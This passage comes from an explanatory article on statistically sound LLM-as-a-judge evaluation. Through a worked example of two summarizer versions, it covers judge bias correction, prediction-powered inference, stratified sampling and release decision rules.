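The team has to measure the judge's errors separately for each version. If it pooled the marks, the specificity would be 28/44 = 0.64 for both, and the corrected rates would be 74% for A and 81% for B, widening B's false lead from 4 points to 7. The judge's specificity is lower for B because B more often makes the one mistake the judge can't detect, false promises. The judge is about as strict with B as with A on other faults, catching 16 of A's 18 faulty summaries and 11 of B's 13.

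In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same problem in real data. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction shared between the two models put it 33 points behind. The interval around the 33-point figure excluded zero, so a researcher who didn't know the right answers would have confidently reported that Gemma was less accurate.

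Good agreement between the judge and the reviewer does not prevent this. In the invented example, they agree on 176 of 200 summaries, giving a kappa of 0.63, which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement". Yet the judge ranks the two versions the wrong way round. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) shows that a real judge with substantial agreement produced an entirely false significant result, and advises researchers never to run significance tests on raw judge scores.

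### Combining a few human marks with many automated ones

The corrected rates don't settle whether A or B is better, because B's specificity was estimated from only 24 faulty summaries. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.69. If the specificity were 0.60, B's true rate would be 0.44 / 0.55 = 80%, the same as A's, and at 0.69 B would be ahead. Dividing by 0.45 also more than doubles any error in the numerator.

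Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many cheap predictions. It takes the average of the cheap predictions and subtracts their average error, which it estimates from the items that have both:

estimate = judge's rate on unmarked items − (judge's rate on marked items − human rate on marked items)

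For B, the judge passes 84% of the 400 summaries that the reviewer hasn't marked. On the 100 she has marked, it passes 84% and she passes 76%. The estimate is 84% − (84% − 76%) = 76%. For A, both rates on the marked summaries are 80%, so the estimate stays at 80%.

The method works for ratings on a scale as well as for passes and failures. It doesn't assume that the judge is any good, but it does require the marked items to be a random sample of the same population as the rest. Its uncertainty has two parts:

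standard error² = variance of (judge − human) / marked items + variance of judge / unmarked items

The first part is small when the judge's errors are rare, so a more accurate judge gives a narrower interval. The second is small when there are many unmarked items. A refinement called PPI++ also weights the judge's verdicts. If the verdicts are useless, the weight approaches zero and the estimate uses only the human marks.

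The table compares the methods on the invented data. For simplicity, the margins ignore pairing.

| Method | A | B | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 84% | ±4.8 points |
| Reviewer's marks alone | 80% | 76% | ±11.5 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 80% | 76% | ±17.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% | 76% | ±10.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 80% | 76% | ±9.4 points |

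The judge alone gives the narrowest margin, but its answer is wrong. The correction formula is less precise than the reviewer's marks alone because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates, and leaves out their direct evidence about the pass rate. The same is true of real data. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human marks alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used later Arena votes and treated 10% of them as the human marks. The correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 points for the weighted method.

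The formula does have one advantage over prediction-powered inference. When the marked sample contains a different share of failures from the rest, prediction-powered inference can be biased, but the formula remains valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that the squared correlation between a judge's verdicts and the human marks should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. His software doesn't report results based on fewer than 15 human marks. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.56 for A but 0.27 for B, so the judge adds little to the reviewer's marks for B. In Fiedler's biology case, where the judge was even worse, the weighted method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

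None of the methods that use the reviewer's marks can rule out a tie between A and B. The team has good reason to distrust B's higher score, but it can't yet claim that A passes more often.

### Getting more failures to study

The team would need about 100 faulty summaries from B to estimate B's specificity to within 0.10. If it kept choosing summaries at random, it would have to mark about 410 of the 500 to find that many.

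The team should sample from both the summaries that the judge failed and those it passed, then weight the marks to restore the original proportions. Most of the failed summaries are bad, but if the team marked only those, every faulty summary it found would be one the judge had caught, and the judge's specificity would appear to be perfect. For B, the team could mark all 80 summaries that the judge failed and 160 of the 420 that it passed, counting each of the 160 as 2.6 summaries. That should yield about 83 faulty summaries, compared with about 58 from 240 chosen at random.

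The AI agent that Husain and Shankar use to find likely failures creates a similar problem. It is good at finding kinds of fault, but the records it picks exaggerate how common they are. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of prediction-powered inference in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. A team should therefore keep a random set for estimating rates, separate from the set it searches for faults.

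Marking more summaries may still not settle which version has the higher pass rate. Even if the reviewer marked all 1,000, the margin of error on the gap would be about 5 points before accounting for pairing, and the gap is only about 4. Testing for the fault she found is much more efficient. The team runs both versions on 200 new cases and asks her only whether each summary reports a promised action as done. B does this in 20 cases and A in 4. The gap is 8 points, with an interval from about 3 to 13, so B is clearly worse in this respect.

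### Revising the criterion and making the decision

The team adds a criterion to the rubric: a summary must not present an action as completed unless the case record shows that it was. Following Anthropic's advice, the team has the judge assess this criterion separately from the others and lets it answer "unknown" when the record is unclear. The 200 new cases can serve as the test if nobody used them to write or adjust the criterion. The judge now catches 20 of the 24 faulty summaries and wrongly flags 6 of the other 376. That is good enough for routine monitoring, although 24 faulty summaries is again a small sample.

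The team should have written its decision rules before it saw the new results, when nobody knew which version they would favour. For this tool, the rules might be:

- If B reports promises as done in more than 5% of new cases, the team doesn't release it, whatever its average score.
- If B passes that test, the team releases it as long as the interval for the corrected gap excludes a loss of more than 3 points and blind readers don't prefer A.
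- In any other case A stays, and the team says only that it found no reliable improvement.

The last rule follows Fiedler's advice to weaken the claim when the judge is unreliable, rather than look for the method that gives the most favourable estimate. The 5% and the 3 points are judgements about harm, which no statistical method can supply. To make them, the team has to ask how much a false promise harms a customer compared with a missing detail.

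B had the fault in 10% of the new cases, so the team keeps A. But B left out less than A did, and an instruction to distinguish promises from completed actions might fix its main fault. If the 11 summaries that confused the two had no other faults, a repaired B would pass 87% of the time and beat A. However, the reviewer noted only the first fault in each summary, so some of the 11 may still fail. The team has to test the repaired version before it can claim the improvement.

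The team should then record the decision, along with the two versions, the cases, the date of the criteria, the marks, the intervals and the exact judge model. The judge model needs recording because, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a score can change when only the judge does, and a newer judge isn't reliably better.

The team should also record who may override the rules. For example, the head of support might be allowed to release B despite the 5% limit, and the lead reviewer might be allowed to delay any release by three days while she collects examples. Each would write down a reason and a date for checking whether they were right. After enough releases, the team would know how often the lead reviewer's objections prove correct.

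### Whether the procedure is worth its cost

If reading a case and judging both summaries takes six minutes, the first 100 cases take ten hours. The 200 narrower checks might take another seven. That is too long to repeat for every change to a prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that reading transcripts is slow, tires reviewers and doesn't scale. It recommends reading a sample every week and reserving structured human studies for calibrating judges or for outputs whose quality is a matter of opinion. It also says 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures are enough to start with, because changes to a young product tend to have large effects.

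The time spent should therefore depend on what a mistake would do. If the team can undo a change within minutes and only its own staff use the tool, thirty blind pairs and an hour of reading may be plenty. If a wrong summary could cost customers money, spending 17 hours is well justified.

Fatigue can also make the marks less accurate. A tired reviewer may start passing anything that reads smoothly, as B's worst summaries do. To check for this, the team can take ten summaries she marked early and slip them back in near the end. If she now passes several that she failed before, she should redo the later marks in shorter sessions.

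*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* argues that grading long answers against a complex rubric is hard and tedious, even for a rested expert. It proposes that experts list the facts each answer needs and have a language model check for them. For the case summaries, this would save a lot of reading and catch most omissions, but it would miss B's main fault unless someone had thought to list the fact that the refund had only been promised.
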